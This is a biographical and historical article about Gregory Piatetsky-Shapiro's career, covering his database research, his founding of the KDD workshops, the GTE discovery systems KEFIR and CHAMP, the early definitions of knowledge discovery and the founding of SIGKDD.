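# Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro: a career from GTE Laboratories and the KDD workshops to KDnuggets

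## Education, database research and the first KDD workshop, to 1989

Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro is a computer scientist who named the field of knowledge discovery in databases (KDD), the search for new, useful and understandable patterns in stored data. Most people now call it data mining. He organized the field's first workshop in Detroit in August 1989, while he was a researcher at GTE Laboratories, the US telephone company's research laboratory in Waltham, Massachusetts. The workshop grew into the KDD conferences, and he later helped found SIGKDD, the group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) that runs them. From 1993 he edited KDnuggets, a newsletter and then a website for the field. In *Personal History and Nuggets of Experience* (KDnuggets, 2021), he wrote that he had run it for more than 28 years when he retired and handed it to his colleague Matthew Mayo.

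### From Moscow to New York

Piatetsky-Shapiro grew up in Moscow, where his father, Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro, was a leading mathematician in the Soviet Union. In 1970 he entered Physics-Mathematics School No. 2. He told Ajay, in *Interview Gregory Piatetsky KDNuggets.com*, that he realized while still at school that he would never be as good a mathematician as his father, and turned to computers instead. In March 1974 the family emigrated to Israel, where he studied mathematics and computer science. He told Jain (2015), in *Interview with Data Scientist*, that he came to the United States at 19 to study computer science at New York University, where he earned an M.S. in 1979 and a Ph.D. in 1984.

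He had read a lot of science fiction as a child and wanted to work on artificial intelligence, but he found a job in databases. According to the CV on KDnuggets' *Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro*, he worked at Strategic Information Systems in Burlington, Massachusetts, from 1981 to 1985, building query and reporting systems for financial data. He therefore finished his doctorate while working there, and both the job and his doctoral research dealt with how a database can answer questions faster.

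### The early database papers

A database is an organized store of records, most often in tables with a row for each customer, order or patient and a column for each attribute. A query requests the rows that meet some condition, such as all customers in Boston who owe more than $1,000. Without an index, the system has to read the whole table to answer. An index, like the one in a book, lists a column's values in order and points to the rows where each value occurs, so the system can skip most of the table. A secondary index does this for a column other than the one that identifies each row. But every index takes up space, and the system may have to update several indexes when a row changes, so a database with an index on every column can be slower than one with a few well-chosen indexes.

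With n candidate indexes there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible sets to choose from, as Choenni (1993) explains, so 20 candidates give more than a million sets and 50 give more than a thousand trillion. Piatetsky-Shapiro proved that choosing the best set is NP-complete, which means that a fast method that always finds it is unlikely to exist. His paper, "The optimal selection of secondary indices is NP-complete", appeared in January 1983 in SIGMOD Record, the newsletter of the ACM's database group. Thousands of practical problems are NP-complete, and a fast method that always solved one of them exactly would yield fast methods for all the others, but nobody had found one.

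The proof restates set cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete, as a problem of choosing indexes. Set cover starts with a list of items and a collection of sets, and the task is to cover every item with as few sets as possible. In the proof, the items are queries, and each set contains the queries that one index speeds up. A fast method for choosing the best indexes would therefore also solve set cover quickly.

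So in practice, a database designer settles for a good set of indexes instead of the best one. A greedy method picks indexes one at a time, always taking the one that helps the most queries not yet helped. Suppose there is room for two indexes and six queries matter. An index on surname speeds up queries 1, 2 and 3, one on city speeds up 4, 5 and 6, and one on order date speeds up 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks order date first because it helps four queries. Either remaining index then helps only one more, for a total of five, whereas surname and city together would have helped all six.

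The greedy method did fairly well there, at 83% of the best result, and it can never do worse than 1 − 1/e of the best, or about 63% (e is the constant 2.718...). If the best possible choice has k indexes, then at any stage adding all k would make up the greedy method's whole shortfall, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/k of it. The greedy method takes an index at least that good, so each step leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the previous shortfall, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the best total. With two indexes, the remaining shortfall is at most a quarter, which guarantees 75%. With ten, the limit is about 35%, and as k grows it approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

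Biographical accounts credit Piatetsky-Shapiro's dissertation with this 63% guarantee and describe it as a result about set cover. It applies to a related problem, maximum coverage, in which the number of sets is fixed and the aim is to cover as many items as possible. In set cover, the gap between the number of sets the greedy method uses and the minimum can keep growing with the size of the problem. Operations researchers had published the same bound for a broad class of problems in 1978, so the dissertation's new contribution was probably to apply it to databases. The guarantee also assumes that adding an index never makes performance worse. It no longer follows once the work of updating indexes is counted, as it is in the version of the problem Choenni describes.

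Some accounts also wrongly attribute the NP-completeness proof to a paper that he and Charles Connell presented at the ACM's database conference in June 1984. That paper is about estimating, before a query runs, how many rows will satisfy its condition. A database system needs such estimates to decide whether to use an index or read the whole table. Systems usually relied on a histogram that divided the range of values into intervals of equal width. If 900 of 1,000 customers fall into one interval and the condition cuts through it, the estimate can be off by hundreds of rows. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Connell instead drew the boundaries so that each interval held about the same number of rows. With ten intervals of 100 rows each, a condition such as "younger than 35" can cut through only one interval, so the error stays below about 100 rows however uneven the data.

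His April 1984 dissertation was titled "A Self-Organizing Database System—A Different Approach to Query Optimization". A self-organizing database adjusts its own structures, such as its indexes, to the way people use it. Other researchers had begun to explore the idea in the 1970s. Three decades later he described the topic to Jain, in more modern terms, as applying machine learning to databases. According to KDnuggets, New York University gave the dissertation two awards, for the best in computer science and the best in all the natural sciences.

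### How the workshop came about

Piatetsky-Shapiro joined GTE Laboratories in 1985. (He told Ajay it was 1984, but his CV lists him at Strategic Information Systems until 1985.) He worked first on natural-language front ends, which turn a question in ordinary English into a database query, and on interfaces for querying several dissimilar databases at once. In 1986 he and three co-authors published an article on "an intelligent database assistant". This work gave him the combination of AI and databases he had been looking for, but users still had to know what to ask.

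The account of how he got from there to discovery is his own, mostly from a retrospective he wrote for KDnuggets ten years after the workshop. He had begun to look for ways of finding patterns in data automatically, and in 1987 he went to a tutorial at a database conference in Los Angeles, "Extracting Knowledge From Data". The speaker was Gio Wiederhold, who with his student Robert Blum had developed RX, a program that searched the records of Stanford patients for unexpected side effects of drugs. RX generated its own hypotheses by looking for cases in which a change in one measurement tended to follow a change in another after a delay. It then tested the promising ones statistically, allowing for other possible causes. Piatetsky-Shapiro recalled that it covered about 50,000 patients and found some side effects that its developers had not known. His memory is the only source for the number,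 and the side effects may already have been known to medicine.

GTE's managers were harder to impress. One senior manager told Piatetsky-Shapiro that data mining was a solved problem, because he could apply a decision tree to the database and get all the results he needed. A decision tree is a series of simple tests, learned from examples, that sorts records into classes, such as customers who pay and customers who default. Methods for building decision trees did exist, but somebody still had to choose the classes and prepare the data, and a tree that predicts defaults would not reveal that, say, hospital bills in one region had doubled. Experience supported the point about preparation, and in 1999 Piatetsky-Shapiro wrote that cleaning and preprocessing took up most of the effort in a discovery project.

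Piatetsky-Shapiro modelled his reply on a workshop on databases and expert systems at the 1988 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It had been a good way to get researchers talking, and organizing one "seemed relatively easy (little did I know)". He decided to hold a workshop on discovery at the 1989 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), partly to stimulate research and partly to show his managers that other people took the subject seriously. The 1988 workshop he meant was almost certainly the one on databases in large AI systems on 26 August, which Michael Brodie, a GTE colleague, helped organize. About 50 people attended, and the program had nine papers in three sessions and a closing panel, exactly the format that Piatetsky-Shapiro's workshop would have.

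### Choosing a name

In March 1989 Piatetsky-Shapiro needed a title for the workshop. "Data mining" was available, but statisticians had used it since the 1960s, along with "data fishing", as an insult for people who trawl through data for correlations without a hypothesis, as he explained in *Who invented the term "Data Mining"?* (Eisenberg and Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2002). Such searches can mislead, since an analyst who tests 100 pairs of unrelated variables at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five of them to look connected by chance. He also found the term unglamorous and, as he told Mayo, Awan and Arya in *KDnuggets 30th Anniversary Interview with Founder Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro*, imprecise, because it did not say what one was mining for. He thought "knowledge mining" and "knowledge extraction" were little better.

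The company HNC held "database mining" as a trademark for a product, the Database Mining Workstation, and sent stern letters to people who used the phrase. It is less certain that this influenced Piatetsky-Shapiro in March 1989. In the 2002 note he connected the letters with Rakesh Agrawal and other database researchers working on association rules (rules of the kind "people who buy X also tend to buy Y"), and dated that work to the late 1980s. Agrawal's first paper on such rules came out in 1993. The trademark dispute was probably real, but he may have remembered it as happening a few years earlier than it did.

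He recalled choosing "knowledge discovery in databases" to emphasise discovery, and knowledge as the thing discovered. The date of the phrase is documented, because it appears in the title of the call for participation that he posted on 24 March. Others kept using the older mining metaphor, even at the workshop, where Kaufman, Michalski and Kerschberg (1989) described their INLEN system in *Mining for Knowledge in Databases*.

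The new name caught on among AI and machine-learning researchers, but "data mining" prevailed nearly everywhere else. Piatetsky-Shapiro thought this was because database researchers, who used that term, had better relations with business and the press. In November 1999 he searched the web with AltaVista and found about 100,000 pages for "data mining" and 18,000 for "knowledge discovery", as he reported on KDnuggets. He repeated the search with Google for the 2002 note and found about 520,000 and 87,300. Both terms had spread, and the ratio was still roughly six to one. In *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996) had tried to distinguish the terms. They used KDD for the whole process, from preparing the data to interpreting the results, and data mining for the one step in which an algorithm searches the prepared data for patterns. Few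 people kept to this distinction, and by 1999 Piatetsky-Shapiro conceded that the two terms were essentially synonyms.

### The call and the Detroit meeting

The best evidence of what Piatetsky-Shapiro had in mind at the time is his call for participation, *IJCAI-89 Workshop on Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (1989). He posted it to an artificial intelligence group and a database group on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups older than the web. He opened by arguing that the world's databases were growing far faster than the knowledge people drew from them. To show that something could be done, he listed recent results, including diagnostic rules, classes of stars and drug side effects, the last of which recalls RX.

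The ten topics show how much he expected a discovery program to rely on what people already knew. "Knowledge-based discovery methods" came second on the list, and according to the introduction, large databases usually come with much expert knowledge that can guide the search. Another topic was how to make a program favour patterns that people can understand. The list also included a topic from his earlier work, "learning query optimization rules". For example, if a program finds that every employee above a certain grade works at headquarters, a query about those employees needs to search only the headquarters records. He also recommended sampling and other statistical methods because reading a large database was slow, although the committee's listed affiliations included no statistics department.

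The last topic was "knowledge discovery as a threat to database security and privacy". Someone allowed to see several harmless facts may infer from them a fact the database's owner meant to keep secret, and a program that finds patterns makes such inferences easier. Ten years later Piatetsky-Shapiro still called privacy a thorny issue and doubted that technical standards for exchanging personal data would settle it.

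The program committee drew equally on universities and companies:

| Member | Affiliation in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Jaime Carbonell | Carnegie Mellon University |
| William Frawley | GTE Laboratories |
| Kamran Parsaye | IntelligenceWare |
| J. Ross Quinlan | University of Sydney |
| Michael Siegel | Boston University |
| Ramasamy Uthurusamy | General Motors Research Laboratories |

Quinlan, a leading authority on decision trees, was a pointed choice given the manager's remark. Authors had until 20 May to submit a paper, an extended abstract, a discussion of a research topic or an account of actual discoveries. Piatetsky-Shapiro warned that he would strictly limit attendance to keep the discussion active.

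The workshop took place on 20 August 1989. According to KDnuggets, it had nine papers in three sessions, on data-driven discovery, knowledge-based approaches, and systems and applications. Quinlan, Larry Kerschberg and Pat Langley closed it with a panel discussion. A slide Piatetsky-Shapiro made for the tenth anniversary, KDnuggets' *KDD-99*, lists the topics discussed, including scientific discovery, fuzzy rules, text and other complex data, and better ways of presenting results. He also recalled that a really large database in 1989 was one megabyte. Banks and telephone companies already held far more, so the figure makes sense only for the data sets that discovery programs of the day could handle.

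Attendance at the first workshop is uncertain. Biographical accounts often say over 60 people came, without citing a source. That figure may come from the third workshop, in 1993, which over 60 researchers attended.

In his 1991 report in *AI Magazine*, Piatetsky-Shapiro called knowledge discovery in databases "an idea whose time has come", a phrase preserved in the online notes *knowledge discovery in databases*. GTE's management was persuaded at least enough to let him start a discovery project in 1989, though he never made clear whether it began before or after the Detroit workshop.

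## Discovery systems and definitions at GTE Laboratories, 1989 to 1997

The discovery project at GTE Laboratories ran from 1989 to 1997 and aimed to build discovery systems that GTE's businesses could use. Piatetsky-Shapiro's biography on KDnuggets calls it the first Knowledge Discovery in Databases project in the world. It was probably the first to use the name, since he had coined the phrase only in the spring of 1989, but RX had searched patient records for unexpected side effects years earlier. At GTE he wrote mainly with William Frawley, a member of the 1989 workshop's committee, and Christopher Matheus, who also helped build the systems.

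The main difficulty was that a discovery program finds far more patterns than anyone can use. A table with 20 columns and ten possible values in each allows 38,000 rules of the form "if this column has this value, that column has that value". Rules with two "if" conditions add another 3.4 million. Most of these rules are false, and many of the true ones are useless. Frawley, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus gave the example of a program that finds in insurance records that every driver at fault in an accident is over 16. The program lacks the background fact that younger people rarely drive, so it would count this as a discovery. The GTE researchers therefore needed a measure of interestingness, meaning how much a pattern deserves a person's attention. They first based it on counts of records and later on money.

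### Strong rules

Piatetsky-Shapiro's chapter in the 1991 book *Knowledge Discovery in Databases* dealt with strong rules, which hold always or almost always. His algorithm, KID3, read the table once for each column and grouped the records by their value in that column. If all the records in a group also shared a value in another column, the two values formed a rule. Rules with several conditions needed a separate pass for each combination of columns. Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant objected in 1994 that so many passes would be unworkable for shopping data, where just 20 products form more than a million combinations.

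The chapter's measure of rule interest lasted longer than the algorithm. For a rule "if A, then B", let |A| be the number of records that satisfy A, |B| the number that satisfy B, |A & B| the number that satisfy both, and N the number of records in the table. Freitas, in *On Rule Interestingness Measures*, lists the three conditions that Piatetsky-Shapiro set for any such measure:

1. It is zero when |A & B| = |A| × |B| / N, which is the count to expect if A and B are statistically independent.
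2. It rises with |A & B| when everything else stays the same.
3. It falls as |A| or |B| rises when everything else stays the same.

The third condition is the least obvious. If B becomes more common while the overlap stays the same, the overlap is less surprising. If A becomes more common instead, the rule is wrong more often.

The simplest measure that meets the conditions is the actual overlap minus the expected one:

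|A & B| − |A| × |B| / N

When A and B are independent, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. The overlap appears only in the first term, and |A| and |B| appear on their own only in the subtracted term.

In a hypothetical table of 1,000 telephone customers, 200 have a second line (A), 300 make international calls (B) and 120 do both. If the two were independent, 30% of the 200 customers with a second line, or 60, would make international calls. The rule "if a customer has a second line, the customer makes international calls" therefore scores 120 − 60 = 60. Dividing this score by the number of records gives 0.06. Analysts now call this version of the measure leverage.

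The same score can be written as |A| times the difference between two percentages, here 200 × (60% − 30%) = 60. A rule therefore scores higher for covering many records as well as for departing from the average. A rule that covers only ten customers, all of whom make international calls, scores 10 − 3 = 7. Ranking such a rule low makes sense for a marketing department, but not for a doctor who has found a drug that harms ten patients. Major and Mangano later proposed a fourth condition, that if two equally accurate rules both beat the average, the one covering more records should score higher. Piatetsky-Shapiro's formula already meets this condition.

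Freitas objected that the formula is symmetric, so "if B, then A" also scores 60. But 60% of customers with a second line make international calls, while only 40% of international callers have a second line, and someone who wants to predict one from the other needs to know the difference. The formula also leaves out costs, so two equally accurate rules for diagnosing a disease get the same score even if one needs a $200 examination and the other a $20 one. Freitas suggested multiplying the score by factors for the cost of obtaining the information and the cost of mistakes.

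A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on the data. Avi Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995) called such measures objective and contrasted them with subjective ones, which also depend on who reads the result. The rule about drivers over 16 could score well on Piatetsky-Shapiro's measure even if an insurer learned nothing from it.

### KEFIR

In their next system, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus judged how interesting a pattern was by what someone could do about it. They built the system, KEFIR (Key Findings Reporter), with Dwight McNeill, a health-care specialist, to analyse GTE's health-care data. At the time, specialists reviewed such data about every quarter and wrote a report on what had changed. *Selecting and Reporting What Is Interesting* (Matheus, Piatetsky-Shapiro and McNeill, 1996) describes how KEFIR did much of this automatically.

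KEFIR started with overall figures for a group of people and broke them into smaller and smaller categories along several dimensions, such as type of admission. In each category, it calculated measures such as average hospital stay and payments per person, and compared them with the previous period and with an expected value, or norm.

A page from a sample report, KDnuggets' *Overview*, shows why the drill-down mattered. Total medical payments for "Study Group 2" rose to $4.1 million in 1993, well below the expected $5.9 million, but the average hospital stay rose from 4.3 to 6.2 days, against an expected 4.8. A manager who looked only at the total would have missed the longer stays. KEFIR estimated that the group would have saved about $934,000 if stays had averaged the expected length.

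The next step was to rank the findings. In "The Interestingness of Deviations", a 1994 paper, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus argued that a program should group related deviations into one finding and rank each finding by the estimated benefit of acting on it. That benefit depends on how much money is at stake and how likely the action is to work. In the sample report, KEFIR multiplied the extra cost it projected for the next period by an "expected payoff", the share of that cost that a suitable action might save:

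| Finding | Change in 1993 | Projected extra cost | Expected payoff | Projected savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay, all hospital admissions | 4.3 to 6.2 days | $2.3 million | 30% | $699,000 |
| Average stay, mental-health admissions | 9.5 to 72.0 days | $632,000 | 80% | $505,000 |
| Average stay, high-cost admissions | 16.8 to 32.5 days | $956,000 | 40% | $383,000 |
| High-cost admissions per 1,000 people | 5.5 to 7.4 | $505,000 | 50% | $253,000 |
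| Payments per person, high-cost behavioural admissions | $4 to $58 | $282,000 | 60% | $169,000 |

Without the payoffs, the second and third findings would have swapped places. High-cost stays had a larger projected cost than mental-health stays, but they ranked lower because KEFIR's estimate of an intervention's effectiveness was only half as high for them. Ranked by percentage change, the last finding would have come first, since those payments had risen more than twelvefold.

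KEFIR then explained the main findings by linking them to others. A rise in spending on hospital care, for instance, may come from more admissions, longer stays or a higher cost per day, and the longer stays may come from one type of patient. Where it could, the program added a recommendation prepared by experts. The recommendation for long stays was to look at concurrent review, in which staff check during a hospital stay whether the patient still needs to be there. Some recommendations were very general, such as prevention programs to reduce high-cost admissions and, because some expensive cases are car accidents, information for drivers about seat belts. Finally, KEFIR produced a written report with charts, which people could print or read in Mosaic, an early web browser.

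The projected savings add up to about $2 million but should be treated with some caution. The findings overlap, because a long mental-health stay also raises the average for all admissions and may count as a high-cost admission. A jump in the average stay from 9.5 to 72 days also suggests a small number of patients. Such extreme values usually fall the next year even if nobody does anything, and a manager could easily credit the fall to the recommendation.

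Before KEFIR, the programs CoverStory and Spotlight produced written reports on changes in supermarket sales. *An Overview of Issues in Developing Industrial Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, a 1996 survey by Piatetsky-Shapiro, Brachman and colleagues, describes both programs and places KEFIR among the first such applications in health care. KEFIR was probably more distinctive in ranking changes by the value of a possible action.

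GTE gave KEFIR its highest award for technical achievement, the Leslie H. Warner award. According to KDnuggets' *KEFIR*, the developers applied the prototype to all of GTE's health-care data. The award and this use are reasonable evidence that the program worked on real data and impressed the company. They are much weaker evidence that managers acted on the reports or that GTE saved money, since the dollar amounts in the sample are projections and KDnuggets gives no figure for actual savings.

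### CHAMP

The project's last large system, CHAMP (Churn Analysis, Modeling and Prediction), dates from 1996 and 1997. It predicted which of GTE's cellular customers were likely to churn, meaning switch to a competitor or give up the service. KDnuggets describes the system as having three levels. A data engine drew records from the GTE Wireless data warehouse, a central store that combines data from a company's various systems. A discovery engine built the predictive models, and users saw the results in a web browser.

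The discovery engine combined decision trees with neural networks and other methods. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match known examples, in this case customers who had stayed or left. The trained network may predict well, but it is hard to see why it gives one customer a higher score than another. A decision tree is easier to follow, which helps a company that wants to know why its customers leave.

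*CHAMP* (1999), a paper by Brij Masand, Piew Datta, D. R. Mani and Bin Li, describes a system that ran on a monthly cycle. It identified the factors behind churn in several regions, updated its models and rescored customers on how likely they were to leave soon. It could do this separately for more than 100 local markets. That makes sense because a new competitor or a price cut in one city has little bearing on customers in another.

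*Automated cellular modeling and prediction on a large scale*, a later paper by Datta, Masand and colleagues, describes supporting tasks such as getting data from a remote warehouse, choosing which attributes to use and checking the models. The researchers also adjusted the models to business trade-offs. A company that offers a discount to every customer who might leave will waste much of the money on people who would have stayed.

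According to Piatetsky-Shapiro's biography, CHAMP covered all of GTE's 4 million cellular customers. The two papers give a total of 5 million, probably because GTE had gained customers in the meantime. He was not an author of either paper and left GTE in 1997, so he probably led the project while Masand and the others did much of the modelling. CHAMP was nominated for the award that KEFIR had won.

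Neither the biography nor the papers' abstracts give a figure for how well CHAMP predicted churn. Simple accuracy would not be very informative, because if 2% of customers leave each month, a model that predicts nobody will leave is right 98% of the time. Lift is more useful. It measures how many times more common leavers are in the group a model selects than among all customers. At that churn rate, a company with 4 million customers loses 80,000 each month. If it can call 400,000 customers, it will reach about 8,000 of the leavers by calling at random, but about 24,000 by using a model with a lift of three.

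### Two books and two definitions

Piatetsky-Shapiro also co-edited two books in these years that helped define the field. He edited *Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (1991), which grew out of the Detroit workshop, with Frawley, and *Advances in Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (1996) with Usama Fayyad, Padhraic Smyth and Ramasamy Uthurusamy. His biography calls both books best-sellers but gives no sales figures. Each book opened with an overview of the field, and versions of both overviews also appeared in *AI Magazine*, where they could reach many more readers.

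Frawley, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus wrote the first overview, which the magazine published in 1992. They defined knowledge discovery as the "nontrivial extraction of implicit, previously unknown, and potentially useful information from data". "Nontrivial" excluded results that a database user could get with a simple calculation, such as total sales for 1990. A discovery program had to determine on its own which calculations were worth doing and which results were worth reporting.

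They also gave a more formal definition. A pattern is a statement, in some language, that describes a subset of the facts in a database with some degree of certainty and is simpler than a list of those facts. It becomes knowledge if it is interesting and certain enough by the user's own criteria, so the same pattern can be knowledge for one user and not for another. They deliberately left the measures of certainty and interest open so that the definition would cover many different approaches.

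*From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery*, by Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, provided the overview for the 1996 book. Fayyad and Smyth were then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The three also presented their framework at that year's KDD conference in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, which defined KDD as a nontrivial "process of identifying valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data".

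The terms "valid" and "understandable" in the 1996 definition revised two standards from the 1992 article, which had already required accuracy and results in a language people could understand. In 1992, discoveries had to describe the contents of the database accurately. In 1996, "valid" meant that a pattern should hold, with some degree of certainty, on new data. The difference matters for a system like CHAMP, because a model can describe last year's customers perfectly and still fail to predict who will leave next month. The requirement that people understand the results became looser. The 1992 article had excluded neural networks because their patterns were too low-level, but in 1996 it was enough for a pattern to become understandable after further processing.

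The most important new word was "process". The 1992 article had described the parts of a discovery system, with a search method at the centre and a database, expert knowledge and the user's preferences as inputs. The 1996 papers described a project that people carry out, in nine steps. For a telephone company worried about churn, they might go like this:

1. Learn about the business and set the goal, such as keeping profitable customers.
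2. Select the data, perhaps two years of accounts from one region.
3. Clean the data by dealing with errors and missing values.
4. Reduce the data to useful features, for example by turning thousands of call records into a monthly change in minutes.
5. Choose the type of task, such as classification, which assigns each customer to a known class, or clustering, which groups similar customers.
6. Choose the algorithm and its settings, perhaps a decision tree if managers want to see the reasons for a prediction.
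7. Run the algorithm to search for patterns. Only this step is data mining in the 1996 sense.
8. Interpret the patterns and, if necessary, go back to an earlier step.
9. Use the results or report them, and check whether they conflict with what people believed before.

Fayyad and colleagues noted that most earlier research had concentrated on step 7, although the other steps were just as important in practice. In their survey, Piatetsky-Shapiro and colleagues estimated that the core data-mining work took only 15 to 25% of the effort. The process model made it clear that the other work was also part of the field. Much of what was new in KEFIR, for instance, was in how it selected, explained and reported its findings.

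The model also addressed the old complaint about data dredging by treating patterns from step 7 as only candidates that somebody still had to check. This gave checking a definite place in the process, but it did not solve the statistical problem of testing thousands of patterns at once, which critics continued to raise.

Fayyad and colleagues noted that similar proposals for a user-led process had already been made in statistics and machine learning. Ronald Brachman and Tej Anand wrote a chapter in the same book on how analysts actually worked. Piatetsky-Shapiro's contribution is hard to separate from that of his co-authors, but his experience of building systems for a large company probably helped.

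The 1996 survey, which he wrote with Brachman and three other researchers from industry and a German research centre, also shows that business practice was far from automatic discovery. Most analysts still used statistics packages, spreadsheets and database queries to test their own hypotheses. Most of the newer applications were predictive, as CHAMP would be, and some were successful. A system that forecast television audiences for the BBC matched the best experts, and a large share of retail banks used HNC's Falcon to detect credit-card fraud. Falcon spread quickly partly because only a few companies captured the card transactions, so a program that could read one data format could serve many banks.

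The survey was less critical of a neural network that explained 96% of the variation in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, from 1986 to 1995. The index rose for most of that decade, so almost anything that rose steadily would have tracked it well. A close fit to past prices does not show that a model can predict future ones, as the 1996 definition required of a valid pattern.

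## From workshops to the KDD conference and SIGKDD, 1991 to 2009

While running GTE's discovery project, Piatetsky-Shapiro chaired the second and third KDD workshops, held at the AAAI's annual conference in 1991 and 1993. His call for papers, *KDD-93* (1992), lists a program committee of 16, up from six in 1989. Only Frawley and Uthurusamy had served on the first committee, and the newcomers included his later co-authors Fayyad and Smyth. He still limited attendance to keep the discussion active, and he asked for lessons from unsuccessful applications as well as successful ones.

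### The field in 1993

Over 60 researchers from ten countries came to the third workshop, in Washington in July 1993. In his progress report *Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Piatetsky-Shapiro described the main trend as a move from research on simple patterns to practical applications. Applications were most advanced where databases were too large to analyse by hand. SKICAT, a program Fayyad and colleagues built to catalogue a sky survey, classified objects at least one magnitude (about 2.5 times) fainter than earlier surveys could, with about 94% accuracy. Astronomers were already using its results every day. Software teams at IBM used a program that flagged unusual values in their data, which reportedly saved hundreds of person-days.

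Other talks showed why finding patterns was not enough. Two researchers from the University of Regina searched ten years of stock-market data for rules. The strong rules confirmed what an expert already knew, and the weak ones were hard to interpret. John Major of Travelers Insurance started with 161 rules that a commercial program had found in data on tropical storms. He removed the redundant ones and those that did worse than another rule on measures such as accuracy and coverage. This left ten rules that made sense to a meteorologist.

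The most serious difficulty was the old problem of patterns that arise by chance. If a program tests 1,000 such patterns at the 5% significance level, about 50 will pass and look just like real discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 patterns must then pass at 0.005%, so the expected number of false discoveries falls from 50 to 0.05, and the chance of even one is at most 5%. The number of tests has to include every pattern the program considered, not only the ones it reported.

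The correction also makes real patterns harder to detect. In a typical test, a pattern would have to stand out about twice as far from chance variation, which takes roughly four times as many records if the effect is the same size. But the number of records needed rises slowly as the search grows, and a search through a million patterns needs only about eight times as many as a single test. A telephone company with millions of customers would usually have enough records, though a small medical study rarely would.

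David Jensen had proposed another remedy, randomization testing, at the 1991 workshop. In the simplest form of the test, an analyst shuffles the column that the program is trying to predict, which destroys any real connection with the other columns, and then reruns the whole search. After repeating this many times, the analyst counts a pattern from the original data as a discovery only if it is stronger than the best pattern in nearly all the shuffled versions.

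Remedies existed, but many researchers did not use them. Piatetsky-Shapiro acknowledged that the problem affected "quite a number" of current systems. At the closing session, Major, one of the participants, estimated without counting that only about half of the work presented had dealt with it adequately. A committee had selected the papers, so this weakness was probably at least as common in the field as a whole.

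Sound statistics did not filter out patterns that were real but worthless, such as the fact that only women become pregnant. Piatetsky-Shapiro recommended concentrating on changes, since obvious patterns stay the same, and judging a pattern by whether it could lead to a useful action. KEFIR, which he and Matheus presented at the workshop, did both. He also warned that even a perfect discovery program had to work with a company's existing databases and spreadsheets, and that new technology was usually only a small part of a successful system.

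### From workshop to conference

Fayyad and Uthurusamy ran the 1994 workshop in Seattle. dblp's *KDD Workshop 1994* lists them as editors of the proceedings and Piatetsky-Shapiro as an author, with Matheus, of the paper on the interestingness of deviations. Fayyad and Uthurusamy also edited the proceedings of the first full conference, the First International Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining, which Piatetsky-Shapiro helped organize in Montreal in 1995. According to KDnuggets, he chaired the KDD steering committee until 1998 and helped turn the workshops into conferences by guiding the change. Fayyad and Uthurusamy probably did more of the work on the program.

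AAAI still sponsored the conference in 1997, when it met in Newport Beach, California. Over 600 people came, ten times as many as in 1993, according to KDnuggets' *KDD Nuggets Index* (1997). They included many statisticians from a nearby meeting, which was useful because the field had a reputation for careless statistics. Piatetsky-Shapiro was general chair of the 1998 conference in New York, which took place alongside a major database conference.

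The 1997 meeting also had the first KDD Cup, a competition between data-mining programs. Ismail Parsa of the marketing-data company Epsilon organized it, and Piatetsky-Shapiro was on its four-member committee. Contestants had to predict who would respond to direct marketing. The committee judged the entries on separate validation data, which is a good safeguard because a pattern that arises by chance in one set of records will usually fail in another.

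The main measure, a form of lift, was the share of all responders that each program ranked near the top. The leading entries were so close that the committee drew repeated random samples from the validation data to separate them. Charles Elkan of the University of California, San Diego, did best in the top 10%, and the company Urban Science did best in the top 40%, so they shared first and second place. Silicon Graphics came third.

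Elkan's program used a boosted naive Bayesian classifier. A naive Bayesian classifier estimates how much each attribute, such as age or past purchases, raises or lowers the chance of a response, and combines the estimates as if the attributes were independent. Boosting trains a series of these classifiers, each time giving more weight to the cases that the earlier ones got wrong.

The competition grew quickly. In 2001, over 130 groups submitted 200 sets of predictions for three bioinformatics tasks. With that many entries, the statistical problem can return in another form, because the best of 200 scores on one set of validation data is probably somewhat lucky.

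The field also gained its own journal, *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, whose title combined the field's two rival names. Piatetsky-Shapiro was a founding co-editor-in-chief.

### The founding of SIGKDD

Piatetsky-Shapiro co-founded SIGKDD, an ACM special interest group that gave the field a permanent organization, with members, elected officers and a budget for its conference. But the initiative came from Won Kim, a database researcher who had chaired SIGMOD, the ACM's database group, from 1989 to 1997. Kim (2004) wrote in *Call for Candidates to Run for Election to The SIGKDD Executive Committee* that he had initiated the founding in 1998. The ACM also credited him with this in the citation for its 2001 Distinguished Service Award, which Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) reprinted in *Won Kim, SIGKDD Chair, received 2001 ACM Distinguished Service Award*.

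Other accounts, including Piatetsky-Shapiro's *SIGKDD Elections* (2001), date SIGKDD to 1999. According to that notice, SIGKDD began with a provisional board, and he was a provisional director until the first election. This is why his biography dates his directorship both from 1998 and from his election in 2001.

That election had six candidates for five seats on the board. *2001 SIGKDD Election Results* (Chang, 2001) reports that Kim was elected chair, Rakesh Agrawal secretary and treasurer, and Piatetsky-Shapiro one of the directors. Members returned 156 ballots, about 11% of the 1,394 members that ACM's *SIGKDD Membership Statistics* lists for that fiscal year. The term was supposed to end in 2003, but the committee stayed in office until 2005.

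Kim also wrote in the call for candidates that the chair had to spend a lot of time on the organization and work closely on every conference, while a director was "basically an advisor". Kim therefore deserves most of the credit for running SIGKDD in its first seven years. By 2004 SIGKDD had about $600,000 in its treasury, and every conference since 1999 had made a profit. Uthurusamy (2006) added in *ACM SIGKDD Service Award to Won Kim* that Kim had kept the registration fee low, set up the group's awards and started a committee to design data-mining courses.

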